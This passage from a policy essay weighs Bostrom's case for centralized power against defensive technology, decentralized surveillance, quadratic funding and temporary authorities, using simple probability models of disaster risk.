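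These controls can conflict with the goal of dispersing power. The online magazine Big Think gives open-source vaccines as an example of defensive technology, because communities could make them locally instead of waiting for slow, centralized production. But a local workshop that can quickly make a new vaccine may need some of the equipment that Bostrom would restrict. If so, someone would have to decide who may use machines that could help either to stop an outbreak or to start one.

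### Defending computers

Better computer security requires less central control than global surveillance does. Programmers can use formal verification, a mathematical proof that software behaves as specified, and sandboxing, which confines a program so that a flaw in it does not expose the whole machine. Big Think also mentions secure chips that protect a phone's most important data even after the rest of it is hacked.

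Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe have studied how the balance between attack and defence changes as both sides invest more. A simple model shows why more investment could help either side. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them independently and with equal skill. The attacker can use only the flaws the defender has missed.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use, on average | Chance of at least one |
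|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 25 | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | 9 | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

More searching for security flaws helps the attacker until each side has found half of them, and after that it helps the defender. But a single flaw may be enough for an attack, so the defender is not reasonably safe until it has found almost all of them. AI that makes searching easier could therefore make computers less secure for a while and much more secure later.

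The model assumes that users install fixes promptly and that new versions do not introduce new flaws. To encourage better security, Buterin suggests making owners legally liable if an AI system takes over their computers or other equipment and uses them to cause a catastrophe. This would require laws and courts but no surveillance. However, nobody could pay for a disaster that killed a billion people, so owners would risk paying for only a small part of the harm.

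### Does defence have to work everywhere?

Barnett and Scher doubt that defence can work against every weapon of mass destruction. They expect some technologies, particularly biological weapons, to be much easier to attack with than to defend against.

If there are ten such technologies, and defence has an independent 90 per cent chance of working against each, it has only a 35 per cent chance of working against all ten. Raising that to 90 per cent would require a chance of about 99 per cent against each. A surveillance system also has to stop every kind of attack, but it monitors people, so one system might work against many weapons, including some that nobody has invented yet. That is Bostrom's main reason for preferring it as a general solution.

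*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes Bostrom's plan as a "one-size-fits-all antidote". A commenter on the post objects that this misrepresents him. Bostrom does suggest starting with partial solutions in the fields where black balls seem most likely, though he warns that these solutions might be temporary.

Partial defences can still be very valuable. On Bostrom's logarithmic scale, halving the deaths from each attack would help no more than halving the number of attackers, but a good defence could reduce deaths by much more than half. In the earlier example, the probability of devastation was 65 per cent with 8,000 potential attackers. If a defence reduces the deaths from each attack a thousandfold, devastation requires a thousand times as many attackers, and the probability falls to 15 per cent. Achieving the same result by changing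 people's motives would require reducing the number of potential attackers from 8,000 to eight.

The easy bomb remains a serious problem for this approach. Bostrom thinks there may be no possible technology that protects against nuclear weapons. In his story people flee the cities, which reduces the deaths from each bomb, but they give up much of what makes a modern economy work.

Some defences could also make war between states more likely. A missile shield might fail against a full attack but stop the few missiles an enemy had left after being hit first, so a state that had one would have more reason to strike first. Detection has a similar problem, because a sensor that helps inspectors enforce a treaty might also help an attacker find the missiles it needs to destroy. Bostrom wants better technology for finding secret weapons programmes, but he also notes that advances in sensors, drones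 and data processing are threatening to undermine nuclear deterrence, especially for states with small arsenals.

Defences may also arrive too late. Buterin says the most compelling criticism of his 2023 essay was that dangerous AI might be only a few years away. If liability were not enough, he would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed a permit every week, so any one of them could stop every chip. He considers this temporary, because a laptop may be able to do in five years what only a supercomputer can do now.

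The pause switch is a central control, but a control that can only turn off chips is much less dangerous than one that can monitor every home. It also closely resembles the Off Switch that Barnett and Scher recommend. They accept that defensive acceleration would be more viable with strict controls on the supply of dangerous technology, which would need much more government involvement. The two sides therefore disagree more about how safe defences could make the world, once central controls had allowed time to build them, than about whether to have any such controls.

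### Surveillance without a powerful centre

If no defence can stop a weapon, some surveillance may still be necessary, but it can be made less one-sided. In *The Transparent Society* (1998), David Brin argued for mutual transparency, in which citizens can also watch the powerful. This could expose a freedom officer who spied on a former partner, or a ruling group that exempted itself from the system.

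But citizens who see an abuse may be unable to stop it, and if every feed were public, a would-be bomb-maker could study the system's blind spots. Mutual transparency might also strengthen the central power it is meant to restrain, since Bostrom, citing Brin's book, says that surveillance could help a singleton to form.

Buterin would protect privacy instead, using "zero-knowledge proofs", which let someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, people could prove they are citizens of a country without revealing which citizens they are. In his story set in 2042, thousands of devices use such proofs to share air readings without exposing their owners.

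Barnett and Scher ask how surveillance could prevent large-scale harm with little risk of abuse. They think it is "likely possible" to guarantee privacy by using AI systems as monitors and wiping their memories. A monitor could report a forbidden act and delete everything else, leaving no recordings for anyone to steal or use for blackmail.

A monitor that erased its memory each night could not connect a purchase on Monday with an experiment on Friday. A longer memory would help it detect slow plots but would also leave more data to steal. Its operators could still retrain it for other purposes.

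### Does defence answer the selection argument?

Bostrom's first reason for distrusting a free market was robbery, which defence could prevent. A strong defensive advantage is also one of Assadi's conditions for a slow-growing society to survive without a world government.

The advantage would have to be very large or keep growing. Suppose that a society can resist any attacker with less than x times its resources, that the two start out equal, and that the attacker grows one percentage point a year faster. The society is safe for

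ln(x) / 0.01

years. If x is 10, that is about 230 years, and if x is a million, it is about 1,380 years.

Encryption offers better protection. Each binary digit added to a key doubles the work of guessing it, so a defender can offset a doubling of the attacker's computing power by adding one digit. But encryption protects only information. An upload also needs a computer and a power supply, which someone could seize or destroy.

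Even perfect security would not stop a society's share of resources from shrinking. Suppose eudaemonic agents securely hold half of all the resources in use, and the economy then expands a thousandfold into space. They end up with 0.05 per cent of the total if their rivals claim everything new, or about 10 per cent if an agreement reserves a tenth of the new resources for them. Bostrom allows that they might claim some new territory, but he expects more efficient rivals to get to the rest first. Their share therefore depends mostly on the rules for unclaimed resources, which defending their existing property does not affect.

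Strong defences would also protect the rivals of eudaemonic agents. An economy of mindless outsourcers could refuse to pay a tax that supported eudaemonic life, and nobody could force it to. A tyrant could use the same defences to keep out foreign armies. Cheap and effective defence would therefore make a singleton less necessary for preventing conquest, but harder to create if the rest of the selection argument were right.

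Defence does not help when people choose to give up valued traits. An upload that rents a language module is not under attack, though protection against manipulation could help if someone tricked it into renting one.

Buterin recognizes this pressure in *My techno-optimism*, where he writes that if there is any competition, civilizations where humans "take a back seat" would outperform those where humans insist on control. He proposes that people first use AI as a tool, then connect it more closely to their brains, and eventually merge with it into a superintelligence that is partly human. This might keep humans competitive, but it also resembles the start of the outsourcing scenario. If the machine part is faster, competition will favour people who keep moving more of their mental functions into it.

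### Paying for things that benefit everyone

Free riders are a problem for defence as well as for eudaemonic life. Some defences can make money, and the start-up incubator Entrepreneur First has launched a programme inspired by Buterin's essay, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers organization that interviewed him. But Buterin acknowledges that many traditional business models depend on the central control he wants to avoid, so he looks for decentralized ways to fund public goods.

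One of these is "quadratic funding", in which a central pool of money adds to people's donations. In the standard version, the total a project receives is the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. A project gets $10,000 if 100 people give $1 each, but only $100 if one person gives $100. The method rewards projects that many people each value a little, and a million people might feel roughly that way about preserving good lives in the distant future.

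Quadratic funding would not work easily for that purpose. Someone has to fund the matching pool, through taxes or through donations that are themselves open to free riding. An upload could also turn $100 into $10,000 by splitting it among 100 copies that each give $1. And Buterin reports that quadratic funding tends to fund well-known projects rather than obscure but essential ones.

He also cites a study in which people offered about $80 to save birds, whether there were 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000. He therefore proposes asking jurors easier questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third. This may work for software, where people can examine what each project contributed. It is less clear which comparison we could use to decide how much to spend now on happiness a million years away.

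### What supporters of defence would have to add

The table sets out how much of each problem defence could solve.

| Problem | What defence could do | What else would be necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Contagious pathogens | Prevent devastation, even with thousands of attackers, if each case infects fewer than one other person | Controls on DNA and equipment, for pathogens that get past the defences |
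| Attacks on computers | Make usable flaws rare | Prompt repairs, perhaps encouraged by liability |
| Easy bombs | Very little, unless people leave the cities | Preventive policing |
| A safe first strike | Protect the weapons needed for retaliation, though shields could make matters worse | Arms treaties |
| Severe global warming | Little directly, though cheap clean energy would reduce the incentive to pollute | A treaty on the remaining emissions |
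| Robbery and conquest of slower-growing agents | Prevent them for as long as the defensive advantage lasts | Secure property rights within each society |
| A shrinking share of resources | Nothing | An agreement on who may claim new resources |
| Changing values | Nothing, unless the cause is manipulation | Voluntary safeguards, such as Bostrom's safety pacts |
| Free riding on the preservation of good lives | Nothing | Lasting public funding |

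Most of these additions require much less central power than a singleton would have. Preventive policing against easy bombs is the clearest exception, because it brings back the whole surveillance problem. For the selection argument, the most difficult addition is probably the agreement on new resources. Settlers who broke it in a distant star system could keep what they took, and stronger defences would make it harder for anyone to take it back.

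## Whether combining the arguments strengthens the case for centralization

Defence would leave part of each problem unsolved, so a supporter of central power can try adding the problems together. Suppose someone gives the vulnerability argument and the selection argument a 20 per cent chance each of being sound, meaning that the disaster will happen unless a central authority prevents it. If the two chances are independent, the chance that at least one argument is sound is

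1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36

or 36 per cent. A person who would not accept a world authority to avoid a one-in-five risk might accept one to avoid a risk of more than one in three. This is a respectable way to reason. Bostrom himself presents the vulnerability argument as one reason to weigh with others, though he does not add these two together.

### What the arguments share

The figure of 36 per cent holds only if the two arguments are independent. If they were certain to succeed or fail together, adding the second would leave the chance at 20 per cent.

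The arguments share premises, most importantly that independent powers will fail to coordinate. Bostrom's main historical evidence for this is the Cold War. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear annihilation was a real danger, and eliminating most of the weapons could have saved more than ten trillion dollars, but decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. The inexpensive ozone treaty is weaker evidence that independent powers can coordinate.

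If AI made coordination much easier, both arguments would weaken. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI negotiators could examine both sides' secrets, report only the agreed deal and forget everything else. Two countries might also bind their automated armies to a treaty in a way each could verify.

Both arguments also assume a competent and well-intentioned authority. A government that used freedom tags to track down its critics would probably also use a tax on outsourcing to favor its allies.

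Both arguments also assume, less obviously, that technology will keep advancing. The vulnerable world hypothesis includes this condition in its definition, and mind uploading needs technology that nobody yet has. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether we have to assume continued development. If development stopped, both arguments would lose most of their force, though slow selection among human families and religions would continue.

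The table shows how much this overlap matters. It separates the premises the two arguments share from those that belong to only one, and keeps each argument's overall chance at 20 per cent.

| Chance that the shared premises are true | Chance that each argument's own premises are true | Chance that at least one argument is sound |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 36% |
| 80% | 25% | 35% |
| 40% | 50% | 30% |
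| 25% | 80% | 24% |
| 20% | 100% | 20% |

The last figure in each row can never exceed the first. If the shared premises have a 25 per cent chance of being true, even a hundred more arguments that rely on them could not raise the total above 25 per cent.

The overlap is only partial, however. States might reach an agreement against easy bombs quickly enough but fail to make one against harmful selection last, or the reverse. Recognizing a bomb also takes different skills from judging which minds enjoy their lives. The combined chance is therefore probably between 20 and 36 per cent, and it is hard to be more exact.

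### A test for centralization

Even a 36 per cent chance of disaster under dispersed power would not settle the matter, because the authority might end in disaster too. If all disasters are equally bad, centralization is preferable only if

chance that the authority ends in disaster < chance that dispersed power ends in disaster

The left-hand side includes both tyranny and any failure to stop the dangers the authority exists to stop. The percentages below are invented to illustrate the test. They are based on the independence figure of 36 per cent, which is the most favourable to the combined case.

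An authority that deals with only one of the dangers and has a 15 per cent chance of ending in disaster passes the test, because dispersed power would have a 20 per cent chance of succumbing to that danger. Combining the arguments raises the risk under dispersed power to 36 per cent. If taking on both tasks raises the authority's own risk to 25 per cent, the case for centralization still holds, and the margin grows from 5 percentage points to 11. If it raises the authority's risk to 50 per cent, dispersed power is safer, and someone who would have supported an authority for either purpose alone should oppose one that serves both.

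The risk of dispersed power rose by 16 points, so combining the arguments strengthens the case for centralization only if the authority's risk rises by less. If the authority's risk rises by between 16 and 21 points, centralization would still pass, but by a smaller margin than before.

A middle option is to create an authority against one danger and leave the other alone. This avoids disaster only if the authority turns out well (85 per cent) and the neglected danger does not strike (80 per cent), so the total risk is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8, or 32 per cent.

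| | If the wide authority's risk is 25% | If the wide authority's risk is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Dispersed power | 36% | 36% |
| Authority against one danger | 32% | 32% |
| Authority against both | 25% | 50% |

A wide authority therefore has to get below 32 per cent, not just below 36. If it doesn't, the best option in the table still involves some centralization.

The test assumes that dispersed power could last, but Bostrom doubts this, partly because human societies have tended to organize on ever larger scales. He adds that if one group would otherwise seize control through a technological lead, a singleton created beforehand might share the benefits more fairly. If dispersed power had a 60 per cent chance of ending in a singleton anyway, and half of such singletons were disastrous, its total risk would rise from 36 to about 55 per cent. Even the authority with a 50 per cent risk would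 then pass the test. But Bostrom also expects that "enlightened resistance" might make a singleton less likely to form if its costs outweighed its benefits, so its arrival is not inevitable.

### When the disasters are not equally bad

Bostrom's threshold for devastation includes catastrophes from which humanity would recover. A permanent tyranny or a future without consciousness would not end. Suppose we count a recoverable devastation as a loss of 1 and either of the permanent outcomes as a loss of 10, and suppose that whenever the authority fails, it becomes a permanent tyranny. The expected loss under dispersed power is

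0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.2

The wide authority with a 25 per cent risk has an expected loss of 2.5, so it now fails the test it passed when all disasters were treated as equally bad. An authority that guards only against selection would still pass, with an expected loss of 1.5 against 2.0. The vulnerability argument adds only 0.2 to the case for centralization, while the wider powers add 1.0 to the case against it.

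The result changes if the weapon could kill everyone. Both dangers then count as 10, and dispersed power has an expected loss of 4.0. The authority with a 25 per cent risk does much better, with an expected loss of 2.5, but the one with a 50 per cent risk is still worse, at 5.0. The two arguments therefore support each other best when the disasters they describe are about equally bad, which requires x-VWH rather than the ordinary hypothesis.

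People will disagree about the weights. A tyranny whose subjects are still conscious might be only half as bad as an economy in which nobody is. If the devastation is recoverable, the expected loss from the authority with a 25 per cent risk would then be 1.25, and that authority would pass again. Much of the decision depends on these weights, and nobody can settle them by counting deaths.

### Why the authority's own risk may rise

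An authority that both intercepts weapons and changes the terms of competition needs more powers than one that does either alone, so anyone who captured it would gain more power. Control of such powers can change suddenly. Bostrom mentions that at one point during the August 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev, the plotters held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases. The coup collapsed within days, partly because the government of the Russian republic, which the plotters did not control, resisted them. If a world authority had removed every rival, no such government would exist to oppose a coup.

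The other reason is that a policy against selection has no obvious end date. If an authority has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of failing irreversibly, the cumulative chance of failure grows as follows.

| Years the authority lasts | Chance of irreversible failure |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5% |
| 460 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% |

On these figures, a fifty-year emergency authority might be an acceptable gamble. But a majority of 99 to 1 would last 460 years against rivals growing one percentage point faster, and an authority that guarded the majority for that long would already have accumulated the full 36 per cent risk. To keep the total risk below 5 per cent over 10,000 years, the yearly risk would have to be about one in 200,000.

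Supporters of a permanent authority can reply that the yearly risk need not stay constant. The early years of a new state are often its most dangerous, and its institutions may become safer as people learn to use them and expect others to obey them. If the yearly risk began at 0.1 per cent and halved every 50 years, the total would never exceed about 7 per cent. This reply is good, but it depends heavily on the rate of improvement. If the risk took 500 years to halve, the total would approach 51 per cent. If it fell quickly to 0.01 per cent a year and stayed there, the total over 10,000 years would still be at least 63 per cent.

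AI might make the optimistic version more plausible. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a regime could keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies of one perfectly loyal model, so its values need not drift over time. This would protect a good constitution from gradual decay, but it would also make a single successful change to the model much harder to reverse. A lower yearly chance of failure might therefore come with a higher chance that any failure is permanent.

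Risk also accumulates over time when power is dispersed. Bostrom cites an estimate, based on near misses, that the United States and the Soviet Union had a less than even chance of avoiding nuclear war. An even chance over 45 years means a yearly risk of about 1.5 per cent. Other scholars, including Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, think the risk was consistently very low. If the yearly risk was 1.5 per cent or more, dispersed power looks far more dangerous than an authority that fails once in a thousand years, though nuclear war might leave survivors who could rebuild.

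A fair comparison must therefore use the same period on both sides. An authority is worth keeping for another year if it removes more risk in that year than it adds, allowing for how bad each outcome would be. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that very rapid technological progress would significantly raise the yearly risk of global catastrophe for many years. If dispersed power carried a 1 per cent yearly risk over a dangerous half-century, the total risk would be about 39 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for the authority. Once the dangerous period was over, keeping the authority might only add risk.

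### Deciding in two stages

An easily made weapon of mass destruction could appear within days, while a small difference in growth rates takes centuries to matter. This favours dealing with the two dangers separately. The world could create a limited, temporary authority to prevent mass destruction and decide later whether to control evolutionary selection, when people know more about digital minds and have seen how the first authority behaves.

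Waiting could be very valuable. Take the case in which a wide authority has a 50 per cent risk of disaster, and suppose that people learn whether the selection argument is sound before the limited authority expires. There is an 80 per cent chance that it is not, in which case they only ever bear the limited authority's risk of 15 per cent. Otherwise they widen the authority and accept the 50 per cent risk, since the alternative is certain disaster. The overall risk is

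0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 50% = 22%

That is less than half the risk from creating the wide authority at once, and well below the 36 per cent for dispersed power. If the wide authority's risk is 25 per cent instead of 50, waiting reduces the total risk from 25 to 17 per cent.

One objection is that selection may be as urgent as the weapons. Uploads that doubled every ten days could outnumber everyone else within a year, and physical growth might also be fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that once robots can build robots, industrial output could double every few years or even months. They compare this with fruit flies, which have brains and working limbs and can double their total mass in less than a week. If a group started with a millionth of everyone else's resources and doubled its resources every year relative to theirs, it would catch up in about 20 years, while a fifty-year authority was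 still in office.

They also describe "value erosion", in which people voluntarily hand one task after another to more capable AI systems until humans have little influence left. They place this challenge in the same short period as the new weapons. Space settlement could impose an even earlier deadline. They think the first settlers of a star system could probably defend it against latecomers, so the first division of the stars might last indefinitely. They estimate that the Sun produces more energy in a minute than the minimum needed to send out ten billion one-kilogram probes at 99 per cent of the speed of light.

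A temporary authority could ban mass copying and interstellar launches until the later decision is made. That would protect the option to wait, but the vulnerability argument does not justify even this temporary power, and someone would have to decide which launches and copies were harmless.

Waiting to decide can also change how people behave. The expectation of falling behind could lead a government to abandon eudaemonic life early, and a planned decision might have the same effect. If groups expected their wealth to determine their influence over the settlement, each would have a reason to grow as fast as possible beforehand. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how more conscientious competitors may lower their standards to keep up with reckless ones. By the time of the decision, the people making it might care less about what it was meant to protect.

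The most serious objection is that the temporary authority may never give up its powers. The Roman Republic appointed dictators to deal with emergencies for no more than six months, and for about three centuries they generally stepped down. In 44 BC Julius Caesar became dictator for life. Suppose there is some chance, g, that the limited authority refuses to leave and takes the wider powers anyway. The 22 per cent risk from waiting then becomes

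22% + g × 28%

which reaches 36 per cent when g is one half. Someone who thinks that a temporary world authority is more likely than not to become permanent therefore gains nothing from the two-stage plan, compared with dispersed power.

Good design might reduce g. If AI systems did the enforcement, their builders could make them stop on a fixed date unless several independent parties renewed the mandate, much as the AI chips in Buterin's proposal would need a new permit every week. But if no defence against the easy bomb were ever found, the world would have to renew the mandate every time, and the vulnerability argument would lead to a permanent authority even without the selection argument.

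### Suspicious convergence

Some people will distrust the combined case because each argument leads to the same remedy. People in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, usually call this "suspicious convergence". Someone who favours a policy for one reason concludes that it is also the best solution to an unrelated problem. The likelier explanation may be that they wanted to keep the policy.

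The suspicion has a statistical basis. If there are 20 possible institutions and two unrelated tasks, the institution best at the first task has only a 5 per cent chance of being best at the second. A connection between the tasks raises the chance, but often not by much. For example, the best chess player in a school is probably good at mathematics, but is seldom the best at it.

How far this applies to Bostrom depends on how we count the options. If the only choice is between central and dispersed power, two unrelated problems would have the same answer half the time by chance. If the choice is between particular institutions, it would be much more surprising if the same one were best for both problems. In the earlier comparison, each of the least demanding institutions suited only one problem.

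It isn't suspicious for two problems to share a remedy if they also share a cause. Clean water prevents both cholera and typhoid because both spread through dirty water. If failed coordination causes both of Bostrom's problems, some overlap between the remedies is reasonable to expect. The critic would have to show that failed coordination is too general a cause to justify the same institution for both. It may be like "infection", which covers many diseases that need different drugs.

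Evidence of bias would justify checking supporters' reasoning more carefully, but it would not show that the remedy is wrong, because a biased person can still be right. A good check is whether supporters reduce their demands when one of the problems becomes easier. If a cheap defence stopped every engineered pathogen, someone who wanted universal surveillance only because of those pathogens should stop wanting it. If they kept asking for the same surveillance and offered a new reason, it would be fair to suspect bias.

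Bostrom does fairly well by this standard, since he asks for less power in the vulnerability argument than in the selection argument. The charge better fits someone who merges the two arguments to demand a single world government. It also applies to people who conclude that dispersed power is best for liberty and growth and also happens to be the best protection against plagues.

### A third course

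Another objection is that disaster and a dangerous authority are not the only options. In the filmed conversation *In Search of the Third Attractor Part 1*, Daniel Schmachtenberger (2022) says that ever more powerful technology is likely to lead either to chaotic breakdown or to the oppressive control that people build to prevent it. He calls these outcomes "attractors", meaning states that a system tends to move towards and then stay in, and asks what a third would look like.

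P2P Foundation's *Daniel Schmachtenberger on the Three Civilizational Attractors and the Metacrisis* explains that the obvious cure for either failure pushes the world towards the other. It describes the third attractor as a participatory civilization that is "antifragile", meaning that stress makes it stronger. Schmachtenberger therefore accepts most of the dilemma that Bostrom's arguments create, but differs in thinking there may be a stable way out.

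The proposal for a "third attractor" is much less clear than its name. What Is Emerging's *Co-Creating the Third Attractor* (2025) describes the term as one of many for similar visions of a transformed future, including Game B, Metamodern Society and the Great Transition. So many people want such a future because the two alternatives are unattractive, but their wanting it is not evidence that a third is possible.

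Supporters would have to answer the vulnerability argument by explaining what happens when one person who has not been persuaded to take part begins to assemble a weapon. They would have to answer the selection argument by explaining why a group that refused to slow down would not gradually acquire most of the resources. Participation alone solves neither problem. Supporters would also have to show that the new order could survive shocks without sliding into breakdown or control, since otherwise it would not be an attractor. Finally, they would have to show that it can be reached from the present world.

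Supporters of a third course do not have to prove all this beyond doubt, however. Suppose an attempt at one has a 40 per cent chance of success. If success would leave a 10 per cent risk of disaster and failure would return the world to the 36 per cent risk of dispersed power, the overall risk is about 26 per cent, almost as low as under the better of the two wide authorities. This calculation assumes that failure would leave the world no worse off, which may be wrong, because a long, unsuccessful attempt could use up the time in which a limited authority might have formed.

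Specific proposals already exist for some parts of a decentralized alternative, such as air filters against pathogens and a shared switch for AI chips. MacAskill and Moorhouse add "treaty bots", AI systems that two rivals could trust to enforce an agreement between them. A network of such agreements might restrain both weapons and growth without a ruler. But MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that the parties could make the agreements last indefinitely, even if both sides came to regret them. The network could therefore be impossible to correct even without a ruler.

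If it covered the whole world and nobody could break it, it would probably meet Bostrom's broad definition of a singleton, and the disagreement would be partly about words. It would still matter a great deal whether later generations could change the rules, and Schmachtenberger's supporters would have to explain how to allow such changes without also letting a determined minority escape the rules.

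### Accepting one argument and rejecting the other

Many people will think one of the two arguments is more likely to be right than the other. Someone can accept that a single attacker may soon be able to kill millions, yet think that patient agents would not be outcompeted by mindless ones. That person has reason to support screening, preventive policing and perhaps global inspections, with an end date if a defence becomes possible. But they have no reason to want a permanent tax on outsourcing, and should resist giving the inspectors power to collect one.

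One can also coherently accept the selection argument while doubting the argument from vulnerability. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* argues that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. If that makes the apocalyptic residual negligible, it removes most of the case for universal surveillance, but it hardly affects the selection argument, which doesn't depend on anyone wanting a catastrophe. Hanson doubts the hypothesis in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, but his 1998 model, which Bostrom cites, predicts that without a singleton, a race to colonize space would use up resources that everyone could have shared. That prediction is not an endorsement of world government, but it shows that doubts about black balls need not extend to selection.

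People with this second view would want audits, rules for claiming new territory and limits on copying minds, but they would not need anyone to wear a surveillance camera.

The earlier figures show how much confidence in the second argument someone needs before wider powers are worthwhile. Start with the limited authority against mass destruction, which has a 15 per cent risk, and let s be the chance that selection ends in disaster if nobody restrains it. With equally bad disasters, the wide authority is better only if its risk is below

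1 − 0.85 × (1 − s)

If the wide authority's risk is 25 per cent, s has to be above about 12 per cent. If its risk is 50 per cent, s has to be above about 41 per cent, far more than the 20 per cent in the original calculation.

Combining the arguments can therefore persuade one person who takes both dangers seriously, but it should not persuade two people who each take only one seriously. If each gives a 20 per cent chance to their own danger and none to the other's, both would rank a limited authority first (15 per cent risk), dispersed power second (20 per cent) and a wide authority last (25 per cent even in the favourable case). Bostrom expects that support for a singleton could grow as the problems it might solve became more prominent. Each side could then vote for the other's powers to get its own, and together they would create a wide authority, which both consider worse than none.
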